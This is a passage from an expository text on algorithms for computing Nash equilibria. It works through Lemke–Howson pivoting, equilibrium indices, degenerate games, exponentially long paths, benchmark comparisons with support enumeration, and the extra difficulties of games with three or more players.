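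To drop label 2 at the start, the program raises x₂ from zero. The variable s₄ would reach zero at x₂ = 1/2 and s₅ at x₂ = 1/6. Since neither may become negative, x₂ stops at 1/6, where label 5 appears. This comparison is called the minimum ratio test. The partner of s₅ is y₅, so the program raises y₅ next. The three limits on y₅ are 1/3, 1/5 and 1/6, so r₃ reaches zero first.

The next variable to increase is x₃, the partner of r₃. Since s₅ must stay at zero, x₂ = 1/6 − x₃/6. The first equation then gives s₄ = 2/3 − (8/3)x₃, which reaches zero at x₃ = 1/4. Next, y₄ increases, because it is the partner of s₄. With y₅ fixed at 1/6, r₂ reaches zero first, at y₄ = 1/12, whereas r₁ would reach zero at y₄ = 1/6. Since r₂ has label 2, the program stops with x = (0, 1/8, 1/4) and y = (1/12, 1/6). Dividing each vector by its sum gives the equilibrium on rows 2 and 3, with payoffs of 4 and 8/3.

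With rounded numbers, errors could build up over many pivots. Oyama (2016), in *Equilibrium Computation for Two-Player Games in Strategic Form III*, works through a version that uses only integers. After x₂ has entered, the program stores the equation for s₄ as 14x₁ + 16x₃ + 6s₄ − 2s₅ = 4, which is six times the fractional version. At the next pivot it multiplies the other equation by the new pivot element, 16, subtracts the stored equation and divides by the previous pivot element, 6. This gives 3x₁ + 16x₂ − s₄ + 3s₅ = 2, from which x₂ = 2/16. The division never leaves a remainder, because every number in the table is, up to its sign, a determinant formed from the original payoffs. This also limits how large the numbers can grow.

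The Lemke–Howson algorithm solves a linear complementarity problem, which means finding nonnegative variables that satisfy linear equations, with at least one zero in each couple. Setting x and y to zero is a trivial solution to the problem above, and every other solution gives a Nash equilibrium. In 1965, Lemke published a method for more general problems of this kind. McLennan and Tourky (2008) show in *Imitation Games and Computation* that the paths of Lemke's method are projections of Lemke–Howson paths in an imitation game, in which player 2 gets 1 for choosing the same number as player 1 and 0 otherwise.

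### The dropped label as a bonus

Suppose an outsider pays player 1 a bonus for playing row 2, whatever player 2 does. Once both players have left their origins, every pair of strategies on the path without label 2 is an equilibrium of the game with a bonus of some size. Von Stengel calls the bonus a subsidy and credits the interpretation to Wilson and van den Elzen.

If the bonus is above 1, player 1 plays row 2 and player 2 plays Right. At a bonus of exactly 1, rows 2 and 3 both give player 1 a total of 6 against Right, so player 1 is willing to shift towards row 3, and does so in the third pivot. During the fourth, player 2 moves from Right towards the mixture (1/3, 2/3), and the bonus that keeps player 1 indifferent falls from 1 to 0. Once the bonus is 0, the pair of strategies is an equilibrium of the original game.

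A path can also end with the bonus still in place. When we drop label 3, player 1 needs a bonus of 3 to be willing to play row 3 against Left, since row 1 gives 3 and row 3 gives 0. The last pivot moves player 1 from row 3 to row 1 while the bonus stays at 3. The path ends when row 3 has probability zero, because a bonus for an unused strategy does not affect player 1's payoff. In some games the bonus has to rise again partway along the path, so a program cannot just lower it step by step.

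### Why the path always reaches an equilibrium

Every pair of corners on the path has all the labels except possibly k, the label that the algorithm drops. In a nondegenerate m × n game, the two corners of any such pair, on the path or not, have m + n labels between them, counting repeats. If the pair lacks k, only m + n − 1 of these labels are different, so exactly one label appears twice, once at each corner. The pair therefore has exactly two neighbours, one reached by dropping each copy. If the pair has every label, no label appears twice, and its only neighbour is the one reached by dropping k.

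The path cannot get stuck at a pair that lacks the dropped label, because the algorithm enters by one of its two connections and leaves by the other. Every edge ends at another corner because the polytopes are bounded.

The path cannot cycle either. Suppose it returned to an earlier pair, and take the first pair it visits twice. If that pair lies in the middle of the path, its two neighbours are the pairs just before and just after it, and the path must return through one of them. Both are already on the path, so the algorithm either repeated that neighbour earlier, which contradicts the choice of pair, or turned back along the edge it had just used, which step 4 rules out. If the pair is the starting one, its only neighbour is the pair after the first pivot, and the same argument applies. There are finitely many pairs, so the path must end, and it can end only at a complete pair other than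 the origins.

Herings and Peeters (2006), in *Homotopy Methods to Compute Equilibria in Game Theory*, compare the algorithm's path to a flight from a ghost through a haunted house in which no room has more than two doors. A visitor who enters a room with two doors can leave by the other one, and can never return to a room because that would require a third door. The flight therefore ends in a room with only one door.

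The argument proves, without Brouwer's theorem, that every nondegenerate two-player game has a Nash equilibrium. It also proves that the number of equilibria is odd. For a fixed dropped label, the pairs form separate paths and closed loops. The ends of the paths are the complete pairs, and each path has two ends, so the number of complete pairs is even. One of them is the pair of origins, and the others are the Nash equilibria.

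The example has four complete pairs. When label 1 is missing, one path joins the origins to the pure equilibrium, and another joins the equilibrium on rows 1 and 2 to the one on rows 2 and 3. When label 2 is missing, one path joins the origins to the equilibrium on rows 2 and 3, and another joins the remaining two equilibria. Papadimitriou later based the complexity class PPAD, which contains the problem of computing a two-player equilibrium, on this kind of search for the other end of a path.

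### Why some equilibria are out of reach from the origins

Lloyd Shapley showed in 1974 that each complete pair has a sign, its index, and that the two ends of a Lemke–Howson path always have opposite signs. The pair of origins has index −1 by convention, so every path from the origins ends at an equilibrium with index +1.

The reason is easiest to see on a single three-dimensional polytope whose faces are each labelled 1, 2 or 3. A person starts at a corner where all three labels meet and walks along the edges on the outside, following the path without label 1. At the start, a face with label 1 is behind the walker, one with label 2 is on the left and one with label 3 is on the right. At each new corner there is another face ahead. The walker turns right if it has label 2 and left if it has label 3, so label 2 stays on the left and label 3 on the right. The walk ends when the face ahead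 has label 1. Seen from outside, the labels 1, 2 and 3 therefore run clockwise around the first corner and anticlockwise around the last.

For a game, the path runs through the product of the two polytopes, which has five dimensions in the example. Each face has an outward vector at right angles to it. At a complete pair, the vectors of the five faces that meet there form the columns of a matrix, in the order of the faces' labels. The sign of this matrix's determinant takes the place of clockwise and anticlockwise. Von Stengel gives a proof along these lines that is much simpler than Shapley's.

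- Moving along an edge replaces one column, in the position of the dropped label. The old face and the new one lie at opposite ends of the edge, so their vectors point to opposite sides of the space that the other four columns span, and the determinant changes sign.
- If the new face has a label that is already present, the algorithm next drops the older face with that label. Exchanging those two columns puts the new face in its proper position and the older one in the position of the dropped label. The exchange changes the sign back.

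Each pivot changes the sign, and each exchange changes it back. The path ends with a pivot, so the final sign is the opposite of the first.

The index can also be calculated from the supports. If the equilibrium payoffs are positive and both supports have size k, the index is (−1)^(k+1) times the sign of det A′ · det B′, where A′ and B′ are the payoff matrices restricted to the supports. For the equilibrium on rows 1 and 2, the determinants are 9 and 14, so the index is −1. For the one on rows 2 and 3, they are 12 and −16, so the index is +1. Every pure equilibrium has index +1 (*Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete*, 2026).

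Since paths pair up the signs, equilibria with index +1 outnumber those with index −1 by exactly one, so a game with three equilibria has one that no standard start can reach, and a game with 31 has fifteen. This happens even in games close to zero-sum. *Enumerating the Nash equilibria of rank 1-games* (2007) gives a game in which every row of A + B is a multiple of a single row, and the standard starts reach only two of its three equilibria.

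The algorithm can restart from an equilibrium it has already found. If we drop label 2 at the pure equilibrium of the example, player 1 moves from (1, 0, 0) to (4/5, 1/5, 0) and picks up label 5. Player 2 then drops label 5, moves from (1, 0) to (2/3, 1/3) and picks up label 2, so the algorithm reaches the missing equilibrium in two pivots. Dropping label 5 first leads to the same equilibrium, while dropping label 1, 3 or 4 instead leads back to the origins.

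Restarting does not always help. Shapley published an example, due to Robert Wilson, in which some equilibria are not connected to the origins by any sequence of paths. The following game has this property:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0, 0 | 3, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row 2 | 2, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Row 3 | 3, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This game has three equilibria: both players play their third strategy, both play (1/3, 2/3, 0), or both play (1/6, 1/3, 1/2). Starting from the origins, the algorithm reaches the first of these with all six labels. For each label, one path therefore joins the origins to that equilibrium and another joins the other two equilibria, so restarting from the first equilibrium always leads back to the origins. The algorithm never finds the equilibrium at (1/3, 2/3, 0), where each player's payoff is 2, compared with 1 at the equilibrium it does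 find.

The index also limits how many equilibria a game can have. If an edge of player 1's polytope joins the corners of two equilibria, a path of two pivots connects them, so they have opposite signs. The three corners of a triangular face cannot all belong to complete pairs, because each is joined to the other two and there are only two signs. *A Stable-Set Bound and Maximal Numbers of Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (Ickstadt, Theobald and von Stengel, 2024) uses this kind of restriction to prove that a nondegenerate game with five strategies per player has at most 31 equilibria, which settled the last open case of Quint and Shubik's conjecture. For polytopes with the maximum of 42 corners, the proof relies on a computer check of all 159,375 possible types.

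### What happens when payoffs tie

In a degenerate game, a pivot can bring in two labels at once. Suppose again that player 2 gets 3 instead of 2 at row 1 and Right. If the program drops label 1 and raises x₁, both s₄ and s₅ reach zero at x₁ = 1/3, so the program can pick up label 4 or label 5. The proof that the path never returns to an earlier pair no longer applies, because a corner with extra labels has extra edges.

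An arbitrary rule for breaking ties can make the program run forever. Oyama gives one game with three strategies per player in which the program loops if it always picks the tied variable in the highest row of its table, and another in which it loops if it always picks the tied variable with the smallest number.

Lemke and Howson's own remedy is to change the right-hand sides of the inequalities by tiny amounts of different sizes. In the example, the limit for label 4 becomes 1 + ε and the limit for label 5 becomes 1 + ε². For a small enough positive ε there are no ties, so the path is unique and cannot loop. The program compares the ordinary ratios first and, if they tie, the coefficients of ε, then those of ε², and so on, without having to choose a value for ε. This is the lexico-minimum ratio test. The coefficients are already in the table's columns for the slack variables.

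In Oyama's calculation for the example, this test picks up label 5. Player 2 then moves to Right and picks up label 3. Player 1 drops label 3 and picks up label 4, but this pivot changes player 1's point only by an amount proportional to ε, so player 1 still plays row 1 when ε is zero. Two more pivots lead to the equilibrium on rows 2 and 3. If the test had picked up label 4, the program would have stopped at row 1 and Left, which is also an equilibrium. The labels at the end of the path remain when ε shrinks to zero, so the result is always an equilibrium of the original game.

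An odd number of equilibria is not guaranteed in a degenerate game, which may have an even number or infinitely many. Ickstadt, Theobald and colleagues (2025) note in *Nash equilibria in semidefinite games and Lemke-Howson paths* that deciding whether a game is nondegenerate is NP-hard. It makes sense to use the lexico-minimum test every time, because it adds no computation when no ties occur.

### How the algorithm differs from support enumeration

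Lemke–Howson and support enumeration both rely on the best-response condition, and both give equilibria as exact fractions when the payoffs are whole numbers or fractions.

But Lemke–Howson is not a form of support enumeration, which goes through a list of support pairs and solves new equations for each. Lemke–Howson updates one table at each pivot, and the minimum ratio test determines where it goes next. In an n × n game, a pivot takes roughly 2n² multiplications. The supports along the path need not have equal size. In the example, the path without label 2 passes through row 2 alone against Right, then rows 2 and 3 against Right, before both supports have size two.

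In the number-matching game, where player 2 pays for each match, support enumeration in order of size reaches the only equilibrium last. When n = 20, it first rejects about 1.4 × 10¹¹ pairs of supports. Lemke–Howson with the lexico-minimum test adds one number to one player's support at each pivot and reaches the equilibrium after 2n pivots, which is 40 when n = 20.

In Wilson's kind of game, support enumeration does better. If we drop label 2 in the table above, Lemke–Howson takes five pivots to reach the pure equilibrium, which support enumeration finds by checking nine cells. Support enumeration can also go on to find the other two equilibria and show that there is no fourth. A Lemke–Howson path that ends at an equilibrium doesn't show whether the game has others. In some games, every path from the origins is exponentially long.

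## Why use exact methods for small two-player games, and how small must the games be?

No known exact method for two-player games is guaranteed to be fast on every game. But given a rule for ties, support search, vertex enumeration and the Lemke–Howson algorithm each find an exact equilibrium of any bimatrix game in finitely many steps. Learning methods, in which simulated players adjust their strategies over many rounds, are not guaranteed to do this in general-sum games.

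### What an exact answer is good for

An economist may want to know whether a game has only one equilibrium, whether any equilibrium uses a certain row, or the least player 1 could earn in equilibrium. Finding a single equilibrium doesn't answer these questions, which are hard in general. For a small game, a program can answer them by listing every equilibrium and checking the list.

Ties can give a game infinitely many equilibria, but the list needs to include only the extreme ones, which are the pairs of polytope corners that have all the labels. Every other equilibrium is a mixture of extreme equilibria, so its payoffs are weighted averages of theirs. The highest and lowest payoffs a player gets in any equilibrium therefore occur at extreme equilibria, as does the highest total payoff.

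Exact arithmetic needs more time and memory as the game grows, because the whole numbers in the table get larger. These numbers are determinants of parts of the payoff matrices, and Hadamard's inequality limits a k × k determinant with entries of at most 100 to (100√k)ᵏ. This limit is 10²⁵ for ten strategies, which is easy to store, but 10³⁰⁰ for a hundred, so each number in the table may then have 300 digits.

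Lemke–Howson may miss equilibria whichever label it drops first, although restarting it from those it has found often turns up more. Varga (2012), in *Finding all equilibria reachable by Lemke-Howson*, describes a project to collect these equilibria for Gambit, a free software package for game theory. Suppose that label 1 leads from the origins to one equilibrium and label 2 leads to another. If the program drops label 2 at the first equilibrium, the path cannot end at the second equilibrium or at the origins, because these are the two ends of a different path for label 2. It must end at a third equilibrium. Varga calls this a usually fast way to find many equilibria of a large game, but it does not prove that the list is complete.

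### Games in which every Lemke–Howson path is long

The only free choice in the Lemke–Howson algorithm is which label to drop first. If one label gives a long path, the algorithm can still be fast if another gives a short one. In *Hard-to-Solve Bimatrix Games*, Savani and von Stengel (2006) constructed games with d strategies per player, for every even d, in which all 2d paths are exponentially long.

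Both players' polytopes in these games are dual cyclic polytopes, which have as many corners as their dimension and number of faces allow. Each corner corresponds to a string of 2d binary digits, one for each face, with a 1 for each of the d faces that meet at that corner. A string with d 1s belongs to a corner exactly when every block of 1s between two 0s has even length. Blocks at either end of the string may have odd length.

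A pivot then changes two digits of a string. In the 4 × 4 game, player 1 starts at 11110000. Dropping label 1 turns the first digit into 0, and another digit must become 1. Only 01111000 satisfies the rule, so player 1 picks up label 5.

The rest of the path depends on the order of player 2's labels. If they ran from 1 to 8 as player 1's do, player 2 would move from 00001111 to 10000111, pick up label 1 and end the path after two pivots. Savani and von Stengel instead swap most pairs of neighbouring labels in player 2's polytope. Label 5 then belongs to the sixth digit, so player 2 moves to 00011011 and picks up label 4, and the path takes 20 pivots.

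Each game has a single equilibrium, in which both players use all their strategies, so every path leads there. The longest path for d strategies contains several altered copies of paths from the game with d − 2 strategies, joined end to end. Counting the pairs of corners on these pieces gives the Fibonacci numbers 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21 and so on, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Adding two strategies per player moves three places along the sequence and so multiplies the length of the longest path by about 4.24. The formulas for the path lengths give these figures:

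| Strategies per player | Pivots on the shortest path | Pivots on the longest path |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 20 |
| 6 | 16 | 88 |
| 10 | 68 | 1,596 |
| 20 | 3,192 | 2,178,308 |
| 50 | 126,491,972 | 5.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 2.6 × 10³¹ |

The shortest path grows roughly as 1.43ᵈ and the longest as 2.06ᵈ. At a million pivots per second, solving the game with a hundred strategies would take about 350 years with the best first label. With ten strategies, the algorithm finishes quickly even with the worst label.

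Support enumeration can solve these square games at once if it tries the full supports first. To prevent this, Savani and von Stengel extended the construction to games with d rows and 2d columns. Player 1 still uses every row in every equilibrium, but player 2 uses only d of the 2d columns, and a random reordering of the columns hides which ones. A program that tests supports of size d needs about 0.7 × 1.66ᵈ attempts on average, or roughly 17,000 at d = 20 and 60 billion at d = 50. The Lemke–Howson paths are still exponentially long. Vertex enumeration is probably slow too, since every equilibrium is at least d edges away from the origin in both polytopes, but Savani and von Stengel did not analyse it.

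A small change to a small two-player game can greatly change its number of equilibria. Savani and von Stengel give a 6 × 6 example with integer payoffs in which Lemke–Howson takes between 16 and 88 pivots to find the only equilibrium. Reordering the rows of player 1's payoff matrix but not player 2's produces a game with 75 equilibria.

### A simpler construction

Walter Morris had already found exponentially long paths in 1994, but for Lemke's method on a single polytope. Turning his polytopes into symmetric games, in which both players face the same choices and payoffs, does not give hard games, because Lemke–Howson reaches an extra equilibrium, in which the players choose differently, within three pivots. The imitation games of McLennan and Tourky remove these extra equilibria and preserve Morris's long paths. But imitation games are square, and those built from Morris's polytopes again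 have a single equilibrium that uses every strategy.

*Unit Vector Games* (Savani and von Stengel, 2015) relaxes the definition of an imitation game. In a unit vector game, each column gives player 1 a payoff of 1 in one row and 0 in the others, and player 2's payoffs are arbitrary. Several columns may reward the same row, so the game need not be square. Player 2's polytope is so simple that we can use player 1's alone, relabeling the face for each column with the row that column rewards. Any corner other than the origin that has all the row labels gives an equilibrium, and Lemke–Howson on the game follows the same path as Lemke's method on this polytope.

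Their hard games have m rows and 3m columns, with three columns to reward each row. There are 3^(m/2) equilibria, and each uses all m rows and m of the columns. A 20 × 60 game therefore has 59,049 equilibria among 4.2 × 10¹⁵ sets of 20 columns, and a program that tests the sets in random order needs about 71 billion attempts on average. A program that uses the pattern in player 1's payoffs to test only sets with one column for each row needs about 59,000. Both counts grow exponentially with m. The length of the shortest Lemke–Howson path grows as 1.246ᵐ, more slowly than in the games of 2006, so the simpler proof gives a weaker bound.

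The same work gives a random game on which the two methods perform very differently. Each player names a number from 1 to n. Player 1 wins 1 if the numbers match, and player 2 wins 1 by naming the number that a fixed, randomly chosen permutation assigns to player 1's number. With probability 1/n the permutation forms a single cycle, and the only equilibrium then uses all n numbers. In that case, as in the number-matching game, searching supports in order of size takes exponential time, while Lemke–Howson takes the shortest possible path to the equilibrium.

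All of these results concern deliberately constructed games. They show that neither method is guaranteed to be fast, but they give little indication of how often a user will meet a slow case. Savani and von Stengel note that someone who knows how they built the d × 2d games can solve one in 2d + 1 specially chosen pivots.

### The equilibrium at the end of a given path

Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani (2010) prove in *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions* that computing any of the equilibria that Lemke–Howson could return is PSPACE-complete. This is strong evidence that a program cannot avoid a long path by computing its end directly.

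PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes. The problem is in PSPACE because Lemke–Howson stores only its current table, which it overwrites at each pivot. PSPACE contains all of NP, so a fast algorithm for a PSPACE-complete problem would also solve every problem in NP quickly. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (2011) discusses the theorem alongside Papadimitriou's earlier observation that finding the far end of one particular line in a very large graph is PSPACE-complete.

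The difficulty comes from asking for one particular equilibrium. We can quickly check that a pair of strategies is an equilibrium, but no quick way is known to check that it is the one at the end of the path for label 1. The theorem does not apply to a method that may return any equilibrium, although such a method may be slow for other reasons.

This matters to anyone who wants a rule that picks one equilibrium as the solution of a game. Lemke–Howson with a fixed first label is such a rule, and the theorem implies that no program can compute its answers quickly for all games unless every problem in PSPACE has a fast algorithm. Goldberg and colleagues prove the same for the selection method that the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed.

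### How the methods ran on test games

A user deciding which program to try first needs to know how each performs on typical games, not just in the worst case. Porter and colleagues compared their support search with Gambit's version of Lemke–Howson on games from GAMUT, a program that generates the kinds of games researchers study, from models of competing firms to tables of random payoffs. They drew 100 games with 300 strategies per player from each of about two dozen families and stopped any run that reached 30 minutes. They used 2.4 GHz Pentium processors, so the running times reflect the hardware of the early 2000s.

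The support search had a lower median time than Lemke–Howson in every family. It solved far more games within the limit in several families and fewer in only one, by six games out of 100. Its average time on the games it solved was often a tenth to a hundredth of Lemke–Howson's. With independent random payoffs, the search solved every game, up to 1,000 strategies per player, while Lemke–Howson failed on some games with 100 strategies and on every game with more than 600.

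The comparison was not quite even. Lemke–Howson ran on slower mathematical software, though Porter and colleagues judge that this explains only a small part of the gap. Gambit also always dropped the label of player 1's first row. When Porter and colleagues instead advanced the paths for all of player 1's labels together, one pivot at a time, Lemke–Howson became much faster in most families of games but still did worse than the search.

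Both methods failed when the players' interests were nearly opposed. Porter and colleagues varied the correlation between the two players' payoffs from 1, where they always agree, to −1, where the game is zero-sum. Both methods did well at 0.9, but neither solved any game within 30 minutes at −0.9. The support search became slow as the correlation fell from 0 to −0.3, and Lemke–Howson became slow as it fell from about 0.3 to 0. Yet at exactly −1, a linear program solves the game quickly.

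A third approach hands the search to general optimisation software. It gives each pure strategy a switch that is either 0 or 1, and limits two quantities:

- The strategy's probability is at most 1 minus the switch.
- The strategy's shortfall, the amount by which it pays less than the best response, is at most the switch times the range of the player's payoffs.

If the switch is 0, the shortfall must be zero, so the strategy is a best response. If it is 1, the probability must be zero. The switches enforce the best-response condition and all the other conditions are linear, so the problem is a mixed-integer program. The solver fixes switches one by one and abandons a combination as soon as the remaining linear conditions have no solution. In the worst case it still has 2^(m+n) settings of the switches to check.

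In tests from 2005, mixed-integer programs did better than Lemke–Howson on GAMUT games but worse than the support search. On games built to have only equilibria with medium-sized supports, they did far better than the support search but no better than Lemke–Howson. Their lasting advantage is that a user can ask for a particular kind of equilibrium, such as one that maximises the players' total payoff. In equilibrium, this total is the sum of the two best-response payoffs, which are variables of the program, so the solver can maximise it directly.

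The ranking of methods thus depends heavily on the test games. Gatti, Patrini and colleagues combined path-following with local search, which improves a candidate solution by small changes. They found almost all known benchmark families easy to solve or approximate. The exception was GAMUT's family of games with randomly chosen correlation, which had also been the hardest for Porter and colleagues' programs.

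### How small is small enough

Gambit's *Command-line tools*, the manual for an older version of the package, describes a support enumeration program with two modes. The default looks for all equilibria while visiting as few supports as possible, and the other uses Porter and colleagues' ordering to find the first equilibrium sooner. The program can fail on supports with ties. It reports these supports as "singular" and may miss equilibria there. Von Stengel points to an online solver that lists all extreme equilibria and shows how they join into larger sets. In 2021 it accepted games of up to 15 × 15.

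The number of corners explains the limit of 15. A polytope for a 15 × 15 game has at most 341,088 corners, but for a 30 × 30 game the maximum is 460 billion. A computer a thousand times faster would let support enumeration handle only about five more strategies per player in the same time, and vertex enumeration about seven more.

For square games, the evidence supports roughly the following limits:

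| Strategies per player | Listing all equilibria | Finding one equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | Easy with vertex enumeration, or with support enumeration if there are no ties | Easy |
| 11 to 20 | Realistic with vertex enumeration, though the list may be long | Easy |
| 21 to a few hundred | Unrealistic, apart from games with special structure | Usually realistic, but not when interests are nearly opposed |
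| A thousand or more | Unrealistic | Realistic if the game has an equilibrium with small supports or is zero-sum |

For games that are not square, the limit depends on the player with fewer strategies. A game with 3 rows and 1,000 columns has about 168 million pairs of supports of equal size, but player 1's polytope is three-dimensional and has at most 2,002 corners. If there are no ties, each corner has three labels, and player 2's strategy must supply the other 1,000. At most three columns can then have positive probability, so the program solves at most three equations for each corner. It can list every equilibrium in well under a minute.

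## What changes when a third player joins?

The definition of a Nash equilibrium and the best-response condition are the same for three players as for two, but the equations that express the condition are different. In a two-player game, row i gives player 1 an expected payoff of Σⱼ aᵢⱼyⱼ, where yⱼ is the probability that player 2 plays column j. In a three-player game the payoff also depends on player 3's strategy k, which has probability zₖ, and the expected payoff becomes

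Σⱼ Σₖ aᵢⱼₖyⱼzₖ.

In a three-player game, players 2 and 3 choose their strategies independently, so the probability that they play strategies j and k together is a product of two unknowns. Setting the expected payoffs of two of player 1's strategies equal therefore gives a quadratic equation, rather than the linear one in a two-player game. With n players, each term contains a product of n − 1 unknown probabilities.

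### Three players who choose In or Out

Three players simultaneously choose In or Out. A player gets 0 for choosing Out and 1 for choosing In, unless all three choose In, in which case each gets −1. The players could be firms deciding whether to enter a market that has room for only two.

If a player's rivals enter with probabilities q and r, both enter with probability qr. Entering therefore has expected payoff (1 − qr) − qr = 1 − 2qr. The player enters if qr is below 1/2, stays out if it is above 1/2, and is willing to mix only if it is exactly 1/2. We can find every equilibrium by considering each possible number of mixing players in turn.

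- If nobody mixes, exactly two players enter. With three In, each would rather be out, and with fewer than two In, a player who is out would gain 1 by entering.
- One player cannot mix alone, because the rivals' probabilities are then 0 or 1 and so is their product.
- If two players mix, the third must enter, since otherwise each mixing player faces a product of 0. Each mixing player then needs the other to enter with probability 1/2. The third player faces a product of 1/4 and gains 1/2 from entering.
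- If all three mix with probabilities p, q and r, then pq = pr = qr = 1/2. This forces p = q = r, so p² = 1/2 and p = 1/√2, or about 0.707.

| Probabilities of In | Equilibria of this type | Expected payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0), in any order | 3 | 1, 1, 0 |
| (1, 1/2, 1/2), in any order | 3 | 1/2, 0, 0 |
| (1/√2, 1/√2, 1/√2) | 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

So the game has seven equilibria. Turocy (2016), in *Computing equilibria in games with three or more players*, gives a game of the same size with nine, the largest possible number of isolated equilibria. A nondegenerate two-player game with two strategies each has at most three equilibria.

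Six of the seven equilibria have rational probabilities, and a program that needs only one equilibrium can print one of those. But only the seventh, which has irrational probabilities, treats the players alike, so an economist with no reason to expect a particular firm to stay out may want that one.

### An equilibrium that no fraction can express

Nash gave a three-player game, a simple form of poker, that has no equilibrium in rational numbers. Each player puts in two chips and receives one card from a large deck, half high cards and half low. In turn, each may open by betting two more chips, or pass. Once somebody opens, the other two may call by putting in two chips, or fold. The highest hands among those who bet share the pot, and if nobody bets, the players take back their chips.

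Nash described the strategies by fourteen probabilities, such as the probability that player 1 opens on a high card. Arguments from dominance and contradiction show that ten of them are zero. The other four satisfy a system of algebraic equations with only one solution between 0 and 1. Player 1 opens on a high card with probability

α = (21 − √321)/10,

or about 0.308, which is the smaller root of 5α² − 21α + 6 = 0. Player 2 opens on a high card with probability 0.826 and on a low card with probability 0.044, and player 3 bluffs on a low card with probability 0.635. All the payoffs and the odds of the deal are rational, but the game's only equilibrium is not.

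Every two-player game with rational payoffs has a rational equilibrium, because the conditions for fixed supports are linear. Solving them takes only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, which cannot produce an irrational number from rational ones. A degenerate two-player game can also have irrational equilibria.

With three players, the square root comes from eliminating unknowns. Suppose players 1, 2 and 3 each mix two strategies, playing the first with probabilities p, q and r. Player 1's indifference gives an equation in q and r, player 2's gives one in p and r, and player 3's gives one in p and q. We can solve the first two equations for q and p in terms of r. Substituting both into the third leaves a quadratic equation in r, so one choice of supports can contain two separate equilibria. If each player mixes three strategies, there can be ten, and with four strategies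 56. Polynomials of such high degree usually can't be solved in radicals, so an exact answer consists of a polynomial and an interval that contains just one of its roots.

The poker game is also zero-sum, since the players only exchange chips. Player 3 expects to win 0.243 chips per hand, while player 1 loses 0.147 and player 2 loses 0.096. A two-player zero-sum game can be solved as a linear program, and each player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium, but neither holds for three players. In *A Simple Three-Person Poker Game*, Nash and Shapley varied the size of the ante relative to the bet. When the ante is about 1.04 times the bet, the game has a continuous range of equilibria, and player 3's payoff runs from 0.123 to 0.130 times the ante, at player 1's expense.

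Nash expected that games much more complex than this one might require approximate methods. Complexity theorists later defined a separate class, FIXP, for exact problems of this kind.

### Support enumeration with more players

A support profile gives each player a nonempty support. With n players who have m strategies each, there are (2ᵐ − 1)ⁿ profiles. The In/Out game has 3³ = 27 profiles. Three players with five strategies each have 29,791. With ten strategies each, three players have about 1.07 billion profiles, compared with about a million for two players.

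The program also cannot restrict itself to supports of equal size, as it can in nondegenerate two-player games. A player who mixes k strategies needs k − 1 equations to hold among the rivals' probabilities, and has k − 1 free probabilities. With two players, the number of equations for each player cannot exceed the number of free probabilities the other has, so the supports are the same size. With three, player 1's equations can use the free probabilities of both rivals, so if there are no ties, k₁ − 1 can be as large as (k₂ − 1) + (k₃ − 1). This allows supports of sizes 3, 2 and 2, and the In/Out game has equilibria with sizes 1, 2 and 2.

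For each profile, the program looks for probabilities that satisfy the same conditions as with two players, but requiring equal payoffs now gives polynomial equations. Discarding profiles early is therefore more useful. Porter and colleagues' search fixes one player's support at a time and removes conditionally dominated strategies for all players in turn until none remain.

In the In/Out game, this test alone eliminates 20 of the 27 profiles. If one player always plays Out, each of the other two gets 1 from In whatever the other does, so both must play In. If two players always play In, the third would get −1 from In, so the third must play Out. Seven profiles survive, and each contains one of the seven equilibria. Only the profile in which all three players mix requires solving equations with products of unknowns.

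For games with more than two players, Porter and colleagues also changed the search order to sort supports by total size before balance, because an equilibrium can easily have unbalanced supports. On the GAMUT games, their search was faster than the two established methods for many players, simplicial subdivision and the global Newton method, sometimes by a wide margin.

A program can solve the polynomial systems exactly by computing a Gröbner basis, an equivalent system from which it can find the unknowns step by step, much as elimination does for linear equations. In *A Path-following Polynomial Equations Systems Approach for Computing Nash Equilibria*, Fargier, Jourdan and Sabbadin (2022) use this technique in the first implementable version of Robert Wilson's extension of Lemke–Howson, which adds the players one at a time. Their program gives an exact finite description of each point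 on its path. They accept that the algebra may be slower than a numerical solver and may limit the size of the games it can solve.

### When the path stays straight

Some games with many players keep the linear equations of two-player games. In a polymatrix game, each player's payoff is the sum of payoffs from separate two-player games with the others, so a strategy's expected payoff is a sum of terms that each contain only one unknown probability.

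Suppose we change the In/Out game so that a player who enters earns 1/2 from each rival who stays out and loses 1 to each rival who enters. If the rivals enter with probabilities q and r, the expected payoff from In is 1 − (3/2)(q + r). If all three players mix, each pair of entry probabilities must add to 2/3, so each player enters with probability 1/3. The original game is not polymatrix, because one rival's entry matters only if the other rival enters too.

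In *Equilibria of Polymatrix Games* (1972), Howson extended the Lemke–Howson paths, on which one label may be missing, to polymatrix games, giving a constructive proof that these games have equilibria. Every condition is linear, so if the payoffs are rational, the pivots can be computed exactly and lead to a rational equilibrium.

QuantEcon's implementation writes the whole game as a single linear complementarity problem. Its matrix has a row and a column for every pure strategy of every player. Each entry is a cost, found by subtracting the payoff from a number larger than every payoff, or zero if both strategies belong to the same player. *Copositive-plus Lemke algorithm solves polymatrix games* (1991) shows that Lemke's more general method also solves the problem, more efficiently than Howson's recursive procedure.

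### When the path bends

Lemke–Howson can compute the exact endpoint of each edge because the edges are straight. With three players, the boundaries of the equilibrium conditions are curved and meet in a curve, so finding where that curve reaches the next boundary means solving polynomial equations. Herings and Peeters discuss two-player and many-player methods separately because, in general games with many players, a program has to approximate the path.

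The global Newton method, which Srihari Govindan and Robert Wilson published in 2003, extends the idea of treating the dropped label as a bonus. It adds a bonus to one of each player's strategies, large enough to make that strategy the best whatever the others do. In the equilibrium of this altered game, each player therefore plays the strategy with the bonus. The method then follows the equilibrium as all the bonuses change in proportion until they reach zero. As with Lemke–Howson, the bonuses may have to rise again before they get there.

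The In/Out game shows how the path can bend. If every player gets a bonus b for choosing In, entering pays 1 − 2qr + b. With a bonus above 1, everybody enters. Below 1, the symmetric equilibrium has

p = √((1 + b)/2),

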